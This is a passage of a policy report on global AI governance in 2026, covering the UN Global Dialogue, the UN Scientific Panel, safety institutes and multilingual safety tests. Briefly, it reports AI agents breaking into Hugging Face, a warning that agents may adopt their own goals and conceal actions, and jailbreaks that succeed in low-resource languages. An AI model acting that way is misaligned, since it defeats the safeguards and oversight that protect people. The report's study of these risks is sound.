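The resolution lists safety and the compatibility of national rules as separate subjects, but the talks combined them into a single theme. It also lists open-source software, open data and open models, which had no theme of their own. The United Nations explains that the themes were only a practical way to organise the talks and did not reopen what the Assembly had agreed. But an agenda determines what people discuss, and open models matter a good deal to countries that cannot pay for closed ones.

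The groups consulted also disagreed about priorities. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank help with building expertise first, while most other groups put safety first. Giving each priority its own theme avoided having to choose between them.

It is less clear how the co-chairs got from 1,532 public submissions to the final programme, because the organisers' reasons for using or ignoring each one are not public. Participants asked for more openness about this at a follow-up meeting the day after the Dialogue, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

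A member state and someone from outside government co-chaired each theme of the Global Dialogue. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* describes the organisers' call for volunteers. Co-chairing gave non-governmental organisations a formal role that they had not had at any of the summits.

### Who came to Geneva

The UN counted 163 delegations and more than 3,000 participants, including six heads of state or government, more than 60 ministers and people from over 1,000 organisations outside government. But the Global Network Initiative, reporting a talk with the co-chairs, put attendance at 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

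Two other large digital meetings took place in Geneva that week, which may explain part of the difference. The UN's figures are the best to use because the UN ran the registration and published them after the event.

Some states were missing on any of these counts. Secretary-General António Guterres told the opening ceremony that 193 nations were stepping through an open door together (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Every state had the right to attend, which no summit had offered. If 163 countries sent delegations, about 30 member states, or roughly one in six, did not use that right.

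Those who did come had little time to speak. All five speakers at the opening ceremony were UN officials. According to the programme on eTrade for all, governments then had two hours in Monday's main hall, enough for 40 speakers at three minutes each. The ministers and national leaders alone would have needed more than three hours. Other governments had to make their points in the thematic sessions.

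### Were 111 of the countries new to AI talks?

In Bridgetown in November 2026, Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. allAfrica reports the figure without a source, and it is wrong if taken literally.

If 111 of the 163 countries in Geneva were new to discussing AI, only 52 had done so before. But more than 90 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration five months earlier. Even if all of the roughly 30 states missing from Geneva had endorsed it, at least 60 of the countries present had too, so at most about 103 could have been new.

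The real number is probably far lower. All of UNESCO's member states adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) counted people from around 170 countries at a meeting on AI governance in Geneva a year before the UN Global Dialogue, though that count included companies and academics as well as officials.

Guterres may have had in mind the 118 states that were party to none of seven major AI initiatives in 2024. People have overstated what that number means, too. Camelli and de Mooij describe the 118 as "excluded" from existing initiatives, and a co-chair of the safety session said they were "not meaningfully engaged" in the main discussions. The original count measured only whether states had endorsed certain texts. It is also out of date. In 2024, 75 states had endorsed at least one of the seven, so the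 90 or more states at New Delhi must include at least 15 that had not.

The European Union made a narrower and more defensible claim in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), saying that the Geneva meeting was the first time all UN members had gathered for a dedicated meeting on AI governance. This is fair if it means that all members were invited, not that all attended.

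### What the safety session discussed

Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, chaired the three-hour safety session on the Tuesday morning with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together. Much of the session was about interoperability, which means making different countries' rules and tests work together.

A speaker for Infosys, an Indian technology company, gave an example of why this is difficult. The company had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rules. Under an international technical standard, "transparency" meant that people could get an explanation of what a model did, while under the European Union's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. A company could meet either requirement and still fail the other. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates added that no two regulators mean the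 same thing by "high-risk" AI. The adviser also said that no system ensures that regulators hear about a failure in another country before it happens in their own.

Bogantes Zamora proposed a modest set of steps to take before the 2027 meeting: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent paperwork, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in many languages. Governments could adopt these without passing identical laws.

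Several governments raised a more basic objection about who writes the standards that everyone else must meet. Pakistan's delegate said that a few states and companies set the benchmarks for trustworthy AI, partly through national safety institutes in which most of the world has no voice, and that the resulting standards would be "exported rather than shared". Pakistan wanted the UN to develop the standards instead. It also wanted the ability to test AI to count as part of safety, arguing that a country cannot trust what it cannot check. Bangladesh asked for binding legal obligations alongside ethical standards.

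Latvia belongs to the European Union and is much richer than either, but it shared a complaint with many poor countries. Models work less well in Latvian, which about two million people speak. Processing Latvian also takes several times as many tokens, the units of text by which companies usually charge. A small European state with this problem could be a useful ally for speakers of Turkana or Quechua.

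The discussion of frontier risk came mostly from experts. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, a yearly scientific review, warned about misuse and about AI agents that people cannot correct or stop. Of the governments that spoke from the floor, France came closest to the subject, calling for work on independent evaluation of models before release.

No one from the US or Chinese government, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google spoke in the session. The United States had sent a White House adviser to the Dialogue, who gave a statement elsewhere that stressed adoption and growth. The AI for Good Global Commission met for the first time the next day. Its members include executives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the leaders of countries including Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda and Togo. This gives those leaders unusually direct contact with the people who build frontier AI.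 But Tanner and colleagues report that the commission prioritized the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which is a different problem from safety.

Statements from ten governments alternated with statements from eleven speakers from other bodies. WITNESS, a human rights group that works on deepfakes, spoke on the same terms as France. A speaker from an Indian research centre was standing in for a colleague who could not get a visa in time.

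At least seven more governments were on the list but did not respond when the chairs called them. They included Botswana, Togo and Iran, but also Austria and Bulgaria, so a shortage of staff can't be the whole explanation. Some delegates may have been in another room, or may not have known when their turn would come.

The organisers also tried to hear from people who had no speaking slot. They asked everyone to find a stranger and spend four minutes agreeing on one priority for the chairs to report. At the end, participants wrote their priorities on sticky notes and handed them in at the door. People outside the meeting cannot trace what happened to those notes.

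### How far a request travelled

WITNESS asked for the Dialogue's final summary to treat false and manipulated information as a safety problem. The request made some progress when Bogantes Zamora, closing the session, included deepfakes and proof of where content comes from among the main points to report back. The chairs also listed shared incident reporting, which speakers from Latvia, the United Arab Emirates and India had raised.

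The summary of the whole Dialogue came out later. It is the work of the two ambassadors, and the UN stresses that it contains their own observations and that governments did not negotiate it. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development if people weigh its risks and countries build up their own abilities.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist and need sustained investment.
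- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These four points do not mention incident reports, deepfakes or tests of frontier models. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* explains that the summary also describes the main discussions, so a request left out of the four points can still appear there. But a delegate who later tells a company that the world agreed on incident reporting in Geneva cannot cite the four points as support.

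Groups that wanted money or legal duties got even less. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) sets out five commitments that two networks of civil society organisations from the Global South requested before the meeting. These included global public computing power and an end to companies' impunity. The networks also wanted to apply a principle from climate law, under which all states share a duty but those that contributed more to the problem and can afford more must do more. The summary's call for investment is in line with these demands, but it does not specify who should pay.

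At the Dialogue, Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge and a network of training centres, and pressed for a global fund. States, companies and other groups submitted more than 350 projects and promises to a showcase. All of this is voluntary, and much of it could have happened without a meeting.

### Equal speech and no decisions

The UN ruled out negotiation at the Global Dialogue so that every country could take part on an equal footing. This helps weak states because their delegates can speak without having their capital approve every word, and do not have to sit through late-night drafting sessions, where large delegations with lawyers do best. No government can block the summary because it dislikes a sentence. Governments that oppose global rules, as the current US administration does, can also attend more easily because the meeting cannot produce such rules.

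A weak state loses its best source of influence when there is no text to negotiate. If a text needs everyone's agreement, even the smallest country can withhold its own, and other governments may offer it a change of wording or some money in return. In Geneva nobody needed Botswana's agreement to anything, so other governments had no reason to offer it anything. According to IT-Online, developing countries would take part "with full standing to shape outcomes", but they had full standing only to speak, and two ambassadors shaped the outcome.

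Camelli and de Mooij had suggested a way to combine the two approaches. The first Dialogue would test ideas, and governments would then negotiate a "roadmap" in the months before the second. The roadmap would have six annexes, including a common framework for testing frontier models and another for sharing computing power. Negotiating these together would let poorer countries offer support for testing in exchange for access to computing power.

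The plan is ambitious for a process with no budget of its own. The General Assembly has shown that it can agree on a procedure, but a common test for frontier models would need the cooperation of the United States and China. The New Delhi summit's text was vague, seemingly because both had to sign it, and the UN's might well have come out the same after much more work. The UN was just as cautious at the Bridgetown summit, where, Global Issues reported, it planned only for calls and pledges.

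The decision not to negotiate seems reasonable for a first meeting. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion that officials and experts held two weeks later. Several participants were positive on balance, and more than one thought the Geneva meeting had given governments from the Global South their first real opportunity to shape global AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and the next steps unclear.

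A second meeting that decides nothing will be harder to justify, because there may not be a third. Participants in that discussion pointed out that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, although the UN describes it as a yearly event. The General Assembly would have to extend the mandate, and governments with few other places to discuss AI have the most to lose if it does not.

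### New York and Geneva in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. In October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They have about six and a half months to prepare, compared with just over eight for the first meeting. The talks will draw on a new report from the UN Scientific Panel, and the results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the Dialogue. That review will take place in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

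The format of the UN Global Dialogue is still open. The UN decides the format and the role of member states separately each year, and consults on the topics beforehand. A government that wants incident reporting or AI testing in small languages on the programme would do better to approach the co-chairs during the winter than to wait for a three-minute speaking slot in May.

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host that summit and host the 2028 one, although Hickok and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that this was unconfirmed. They worry that fewer people from the Global Majority will attend once the series returns to Europe, and that the subjects India put forward will get lower priority. The Swiss government can largely decide who attends and what is discussed, and it is not obliged to follow India's example.

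The people who write the summary of the New York meeting will have much of the influence there. One of the two writers will be the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country with about 50,000 people and no frontier AI company.

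## Experts and evidence: scientific panels and safety testing

When two ambassadors sum up the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, they will have a new report from the UN Scientific Panel. A researcher from a weak country who gets a finding into that report can reach every government without a speaking slot or a vote. A frontier company can easily ignore a speech by Burkina Faso's delegate, but it will find it harder to ignore a careful test showing that its model gives dangerous medical advice in Mooré, the country's most widely spoken language. Testing bodies produce this kind of evidence, and scientific panels decide which of it is good enough to present to governments.

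### How forty people joined the UN Scientific Panel

According to the United Nations, an open call for members ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Secretary-General Guterres then proposed a list of forty, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, with no more than two members of any nationality. About one applicant in 65 got a three-year term.

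The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre (2026), a think tank that developing countries run jointly. The United States, which hosts most of the frontier companies, voted against, although it had let the Panel be created by consensus six months earlier. Its delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Paraguay also voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 member states did not vote, which may reflect absence as much as doubts about the Panel. Two Americans still sit on the Panel, because members serve in a personal capacity.

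The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), to give it its full name, lists its members by nationality. Grouping them by UN region, with Türkiye in the Western group, gives this result:

| UN regional group | Members | Share of the Panel | Share of UN member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
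| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 12% |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 38% | 15% |

The Western group has two and a half times as many seats as it would have if seats were shared out by number of states. But by population, Africa's share is about right, and Asia is the most underrepresented region, with more than half of the world's people and a quarter of the seats. Small states did fairly well. Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which together have well under a million people, have one member each, the same number as India.

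Panel members' nationality is a poor guide to where they work. Rita Orji of Nigeria teaches in Canada, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal in the United States, and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt in Switzerland. Others, such as Vukosi Marivate in Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende in Kampala, work closer to the problems that weak countries want the Panel to study. Both build language technology for African languages.

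Most members work at universities or research institutes. Four have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. One of the four, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia, works for Microsoft in Nairobi and so counts as both an African and a corporate member.

### The quarrel over independence

Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had negotiated on AI at the UN for the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries. He recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a limited link to the Panel, through which they could give guidance on its administration and governance. Countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

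The northern countries largely won. Governments may suggest names, but they do not review the Panel's drafts. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for its working methods, so they passed a vague resolution and left the rules of procedure open.

The bloc had a precedent in the UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose the panel's questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A minister who has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as foreign propaganda, which is an advantage for countries that suspect Western science of serving Western interests.

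The IPCC's procedure is also too slow to be useful for AI, since a full cycle of reports takes six or seven years. It favours large delegations as well. The meeting in Interlaken that approved its 2023 synthesis report overran by two days, and many delegates from developing countries had to leave before the end. A government role would also have given ministries a say over chapters on surveillance and censorship, which would probably have harmed citizens of repressive states more than it helped them.

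The climate panel and the AI Panel now draw similar shares of their experts from developing countries. Developing countries and former communist economies supplied about 44% of the experts for the climate panel's sixth assessment and about half for the seventh. Half of the AI Panel's members also come from developing countries, if one counts Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and all of the Asia-Pacific group except Japan and South Korea. But the climate panel picks several hundred authors for each cycle, so it can include many more specialists on, say, the Sahel than the AI Panel, whose forty members must cover every subject and region.

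### Money and conflicts of interest

Both sides in the negotiations agreed that the Panel should be independent of technology companies. The UN requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could cause a conflict. Members promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else.

These rules have not prevented criticism. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The Panel says it could not have done its work without four donors, none of them from a developing country: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy.

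There is little sign that such ties have made the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lenient with the companies. Its first thematic brief, in September 2026, was about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. However, some donors who invested in AI companies also fund research on extreme risks, and they might be pleased that the Panel started with that subject. Nothing shows that they influenced the choice, and the incident was an obvious subject, but a country that cares more about welfare algorithms has a fair reason to ask where the money comes from.

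Oweke describes another dispute, over the UN's role. Governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative help, and were unwilling to give the job to its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone. But the head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which also includes staff from other agencies. The UN states that it does not review or approve the findings, and the editors answer to the Panel on matters of substance.

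### What the Panel has reported about the Global South

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its *Preliminary Report* in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The report came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the Geneva Dialogue. The full text is available in English and French, and a summary is available in all six official UN languages.

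Much of the report deals with the unequal distribution of AI, including these findings:

- More than 7,000 languages exist, and over 1,000 of them have the digital and social foundations for use in AI systems, but developers train and test models for only a small fraction.
- Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English.
- Safeguards may miss local kinds of crime, such as a scam in an East African language that uses mobile money.
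- The Global South is especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the damage and recover.
- In 11 countries of the Global South, people used AI to turn the pictures of an estimated 1.2 million children into sexualised images.

The Panel also concluded that most governments, including many rich ones, cannot assess the most capable models. It suggested national and regional safety institutes, and temporary postings in which regulators learn from technical specialists. It thought coalitions of countries might have to pool data, money, computing power and staff to develop AI themselves. The Panel presented these as options because its mandate bars it from prescribing policy.

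For weak polities, a more important consequence of the Panel's mandate is that a harm nobody has studied is unlikely to appear in its reports, however many Africans sit on the Panel. The Panel summarises existing research and does not carry out its own, and it observed that studies of AI's effects come mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. It also repeats errors from its sources, such as the overstated claim that 118 countries are not engaged in major discussions on AI governance.

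The second thematic brief, on building AI capacity, came out on 22 November 2026, the day before the Bridgetown summit. The Panel said countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). It considered data the most reusable investment, but currently the least funded. A government could adapt an open model to a local language at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local text.

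UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from a network of UN staff, discusses safety mainly in relation to language. It reports that people can get round a model's safeguards more easily in some less-resourced languages. The Panel recommends test questions that native speakers have helped to write. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) adds that the Panel wants governments to test models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services. The article also cites OECD figures showing that rich countries have gaps in their own safeguards, since 83% of OECD members have a body responsible for AI in government but only 39% require a risk assessment before use.

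The brief is too optimistic on one point. The Panel thinks countries can avoid many of AI's risks by building narrow systems or adapting open models, while making sure that frontier models have effective guardrails. This is true of risks from systems that a country chooses to use, but the approach does not protect a country against an agent that attacks from abroad. The Panel's September brief itself warned that a local failure could spread across borders.

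An article in Tech Policy Press also raises a political objection to the UN's general approach. It argues that since 2019 the UN has treated the spread of AI as inevitable and necessary, and has mostly asked how more countries can join the AI economy. The writer fears that this deepens these countries' dependence on northern infrastructure. The November brief partly answers the criticism, because adapting an open model reduces dependence on a single supplier. But somebody abroad usually built the model and owns the rented chips, and the brief offers little support to a government that would rather use less AI.

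### What an AI safety institute does

Panels depend on other people's tests, and governments set up AI safety institutes partly to run their own. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two at the time of the Bletchley summit. Both institutes have since replaced "safety" in their names, the British one with "security" and the American one with "standards and innovation".

A typical test starts with a specific danger, such as a model helping a beginner break into a hospital's computers. Specialists write tasks that resemble steps in such an attack. They run the model on them, often many times and with different tools, and grade the results. They may also try prompts meant to get past the model's safeguards. If they have access before release, they report to the developer, which can then fix the problem, delay the release or do neither. Few institutes can order a company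 to do anything, and the UN Scientific Panel notes that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

The institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as founding members. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare methods, agree on how to report results, and sometimes all run the same test. The network does not license models or set binding rules. Weaker members can learn how to test from stronger ones, but they do not get the same models to test, because the network cannot give members access to unreleased models. Each institute negotiates that access with the companies itself.

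### Kenya's place in the network

Kenya was a founding member, though it had no testing institute close to the scale of Britain's. The United Kingdom gave the team that became its institute an initial £100 million. Kenya could offer knowledge of African conditions, a growing technology industry, and speakers of Swahili, which tens of millions of people in East Africa use.

Kenya's clearest contribution has been to the network's joint tests, which included Kiswahili. Membership also gives Kenya standing. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, complained in New Delhi in February 2026 that Kenya was the only member from the Global South. That leaves out Singapore, but Kenya is the only member from Africa or Latin America.

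There is little public evidence that Kenya has changed the network's priorities. It has taken part in exercises that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom designed and led. This is a reasonable start, but a country that only translates and grades other people's questions has little control over which dangers the network looks for.

### The joint multilingual tests

The network's most relevant exercise for weak polities took place in 2025, under Singapore's leadership. The institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering five areas:

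- violent crime
- non-violent crime
- breaches of privacy
- violations of intellectual property
- resistance to "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards

For each answer, the testers asked whether the model had behaved acceptably, for instance by refusing a harmful request. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the language checked them.

The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and the size of the gap varied by language and type of harm. They were weakest against jailbreaks. The AI grader and the human graders also disagreed to varying degrees. This matters because an AI grader that processes Kiswahili poorly may mark a dangerous answer as safe. A company that relies on automatic grading could then publish a good score for a language in which its model is unsafe.

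The results are better for showing a general pattern than for ranking languages. If the 6,000 prompts were spread evenly over ten languages and five areas, each combination would have about 120. If a model behaves acceptably on 80% of those, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 10 percentage points between two languages in one area, or somewhat less because the testers used the same questions in each language. A difference of three or four points in a single area is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference.

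Translated questions show whether a model handles the same danger equally well in two languages, but they cannot reveal dangers that the original writers never considered. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example in New Delhi. In some local languages, people say a pregnant woman has "thrown away water" when her waters have broken. A model that takes the phrase literally may miss an emergency, and a test translated from English would not include the phrase.

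Much work also remains on language coverage. Swahili and Telugu each have tens of millions of speakers, a body of literature and a presence online. None of the ten languages would have helped the patient in Turkana who cannot read English or Swahili.

The institutes later ran a joint exercise on AI agents. Singapore led the work on leaked information and fraud, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity. Agents are harder to test in several languages because they take many steps, and an early misunderstanding can affect every later step.

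### Why a gap in one language affects everyone

In a 2023 paper, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 520 harmful requests translated into languages with different amounts of digital text. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but it complied with 79% of them in at least one of a small group of languages with little digital text.

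The usual explanation is that a model learns a language from general text but learns to refuse harmful requests mainly from examples in English and a few other widely spoken languages. Its abilities therefore carry over to smaller languages better than its refusals do.

The 79% figure counts a success in any of several languages, so the rate for a single language was lower. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and companies have had three years to fix the problem. They have probably reduced it a good deal, since the network's 2025 tests found much smaller gaps, though those tests used different models and methods. According to the UN Scientific Panel's November brief, however, companies have not removed the problem.

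The finding that a model's safeguards can be weaker in some languages may be the most useful in the field for politically weak countries. Someone who wants to misuse a model does not have to speak those languages, because translation software is free. A gap in the safeguards for a small African language is therefore a danger to people in California. This gives the company a selfish reason to close the gap, whereas it might regard better medical advice in that language as charity. Researchers who know the language have expertise the company needs, and they can reasonably ask for access and payment in return.

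### New bodies in Africa and Asia

Most countries will not have a safety institute soon. Several organisations are trying to supply the missing research and testing, but so far they have more people and plans than test results.

The ILINA Program in Nairobi mainly trains African researchers who are early in their careers. It gives them time and supervision to work on AI governance and technical safety, and publishes some of their work. Grace Chege's contribution to the Brookings series on the Global Majority is an example of what such a programme can achieve. The programme's effects are hard to measure because a good researcher may take ten years to become influential and may do so in another country.

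The ASEAN AI Safety Network belongs to the governments of Southeast Asia. Malaysia promoted it while chairing ASEAN in 2025. In Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, says a permanent body would keep attention on AI safety when governments change. He also wants it to help with enforcement, so that standards are not merely "strong on paper", and to maintain the expertise to anticipate new risks. These were still aims in February 2026, and the minister presented no tests or shared rules.

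The network can draw on Singapore, which has far more experience than its neighbours. In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models. Participants worked in English and in their own languages, and most of the biased answers they found were in the regional languages. The developers, including Anthropic and Meta, took part, so the evidence went directly to those who could use it. Because participants were deliberately looking for bias, the counts do not show how often ordinary users meet such answers.

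The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI started at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the following year:

- tests of AI models in several languages
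- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in reporting incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, including for effects on labour markets
- an assessment of how well AI health tools serve clinicians

This is an ambitious list for a new network of civil society and research organisations, which had no results to show at its launch. Some of its members had already done relevant work, however. The South African centre, for example, had published a comparison of responsible AI policies in 138 countries. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, belongs to both the network and the UN Scientific Panel. At the launch he warned that several AI safety networks were starting at once, and said they should coordinate rather than compete.

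An African AI safety institute exists only as a proposal. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* recommended one in 2025, along with tests in at least 25 African languages and a yearly forum under the African Union. A shared institute makes sense because one team could serve dozens of countries that cannot afford their own. But the Union depends on foreign donors for much of its budget, and its members would have to agree on a host, a director and a list of languages. A smaller group of willing countries could probably start sooner.

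Natasha Crampton of Microsoft raised a problem that all of these bodies face, which is how to repeat careful local work across thousands of languages and keep it up to date. Masakhane's language hub, for example, works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Money is probably a smaller part of the problem than it seems. If translating a question and paying a speaker to grade the answer cost $5, testing one model on 600 questions in each of 1,000 languages would cost $3 million, which a frontier company could easily afford. Finding and training reliable graders in 1,000 languages would be much harder, and they would have to grade new answers whenever the model changed.

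### Whether local evidence has changed anything

Local evidence has clearly affected reports. In 2025, Hellina Nigatu and colleagues published a study of machine translation for health care in Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The UN Scientific Panel used examples from the study in July 2026, including the mistranslation of "antibiotics" as "insecticides". It concluded that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use in a language unless someone has adapted and tested them for it. By November, the Panel was advising every government to test AI systems in its own languages, and Guterres promoted the same idea in Bridgetown, according to allAfrica. The Tigrinya study was one of many sources, but it reached the UN about a year after it appeared at a specialist conference.

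The effect on companies is less certain. In New Delhi, leading AI developers made voluntary commitments to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests in more languages. Abhishek Singh, who led India's work on the summit, called this a huge achievement. Researchers had complained for years that tests were mostly in English. Their work probably contributed to the commitments, but India's position as host and its large market may have mattered more. The commitments will become meaningful when companies publish results for individual languages, including poor ones.

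Local work has changed some models, mostly by expanding what they can do. About 3,000 people from 119 countries helped the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian company, build Aya, an open model that works in 101 languages. In September 2026, Morocco's digital ministry and the French company Mistral announced two tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija. A model that understands Darija is likely to make fewer dangerous mistakes in it, but it won't necessarily refuse harmful requests. It is much harder to find a frontier developer that publicly credits an African or South Asian safety test with a change to a model's safeguards. Companies seldom explain such changes, so some cases may be unreported.

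Formal standards have shown the least effect. The network's joint tests have improved shared methods, and the UN Scientific Panel's advice gives officials something to cite, but neither obliges a company to test in Kiswahili before selling to a Kenyan hospital. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the New Delhi meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Aneja proposed procurement as a remedy, since a health ministry can refuse to buy a model until the seller shows it has passed a test in the patients' languages. A ministry in a small country would have to be willing to go without the product, or find enough other buyers to make the same demand.

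## Bargaining power of states that do not build frontier AI

A small health ministry that refuses to buy an untested model goes without it, and the company may hardly notice the lost sale. UN Secretary-General Guterres told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (UN News, 2026). A seat lets a delegate explain what a country wants, but other parties usually agree only if the country has something to offer or withhold.

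### How two sides divide the gains

The mathematician John Nash published a simple model of bargaining in 1950. Each side has a walk-away value, which is what it gets if the talks fail. An agreement is worth making only if it creates more than the two walk-away values together. If the sides can divide the value freely, like money, each gets its walk-away value plus half of what agreement adds:

side's share = its walk-away value + ½ × (total value − both walk-away values)

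Nash derived the equal split from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, such as that the sides waste nothing and that two sides in identical positions get the same. He proved that the only rule that meets all the conditions is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains over their walk-away values. When the sides are dividing a fixed sum, that product is largest if the gains are equal.

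Suppose a state wants to buy an AI system for its clinics from a company, and a deal would be worth 100 in total to the two sides. If the talks fail, the company can use the same staff and chips to serve the state's neighbours, which would be worth 60 to the company. The state has no alternative, so its walk-away value is 0. These numbers are invented.

| Invented case | Company's walk-away value | Buyers' walk-away value | What agreement adds | Company gets | Buyers get |
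|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state alone | 60 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Buyers act as a bloc | 30 | 0 | 70 | 65 | 35 |
| One state with a usable open model | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| One state facing tariffs if it refuses | 60 | −20 | 60 | 90 | 10 |

In the second case, the neighbours negotiate together with the state, so the company can no longer take its business to one of them. In the third, the state needs no allies because it has adapted an open model that it could use instead. In the fourth, a powerful government has threatened to punish the state for holding out. A speech in Geneva changes these numbers only if it leads somebody to take one of these steps.

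The model assumes that both sides are equally patient, but a government facing an election may accept less to reach a deal sooner. It also assumes that each side knows the other's walk-away value, but few ministries know what a frontier company could earn elsewhere. The bloc's members would still have to divide their 35 among themselves. A real bloc would also bring more business than one state, so the total would be more than 100.

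The formula also treats the deal's value as a single sum. A minister might take the state's share as a discount when patients would rather have had safety tests in their own language. The model also leaves out people outside the deal, such as those whom an agent running on the company's system might attack.

### The Group of 77

Developing countries have negotiated as a bloc since 1964, when 77 of them issued a joint declaration at a UN trade conference in Geneva. The Group of 77 now has 134 members and often negotiates with China. One member speaks for the whole group, which helps missions that have only two diplomats and cannot follow every meeting. If all 134 voted together, they would have more than two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly.

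But Assembly resolutions seldom bind governments, let alone companies. In 1974 the group used its majority to get the Assembly to adopt a declaration on a New International Economic Order, which called for fairer prices for raw materials and more control over multinational companies. Rich countries largely ignored it.

The group did better at the 2022 climate conference in Egypt. Pakistan, which had just had catastrophic floods, chaired the group, and the members held together in demanding a fund for losses from climate change. Rich countries had resisted this for years but gave way at the end of the conference. But the payments have been small. Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), a fact-checking page, reports that the fund set aside $20 million for Nepal's floods of August 2026, less than 1% of the estimated cost of recovery. In November 2026, Barbados's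 prime minister, Mia Mottley, said of climate promises that "pledges are not payments," according to Williams (2026), in *Mottley urges action as climate pledges decline*.

The group has achieved less on AI. It lost the argument over whether governments should have a role in guiding the UN Scientific Panel. It has had more success in getting help with AI skills and infrastructure onto the UN's agenda, but the main plan to fund that help, Guterres's $3 billion Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, is still only a proposal.

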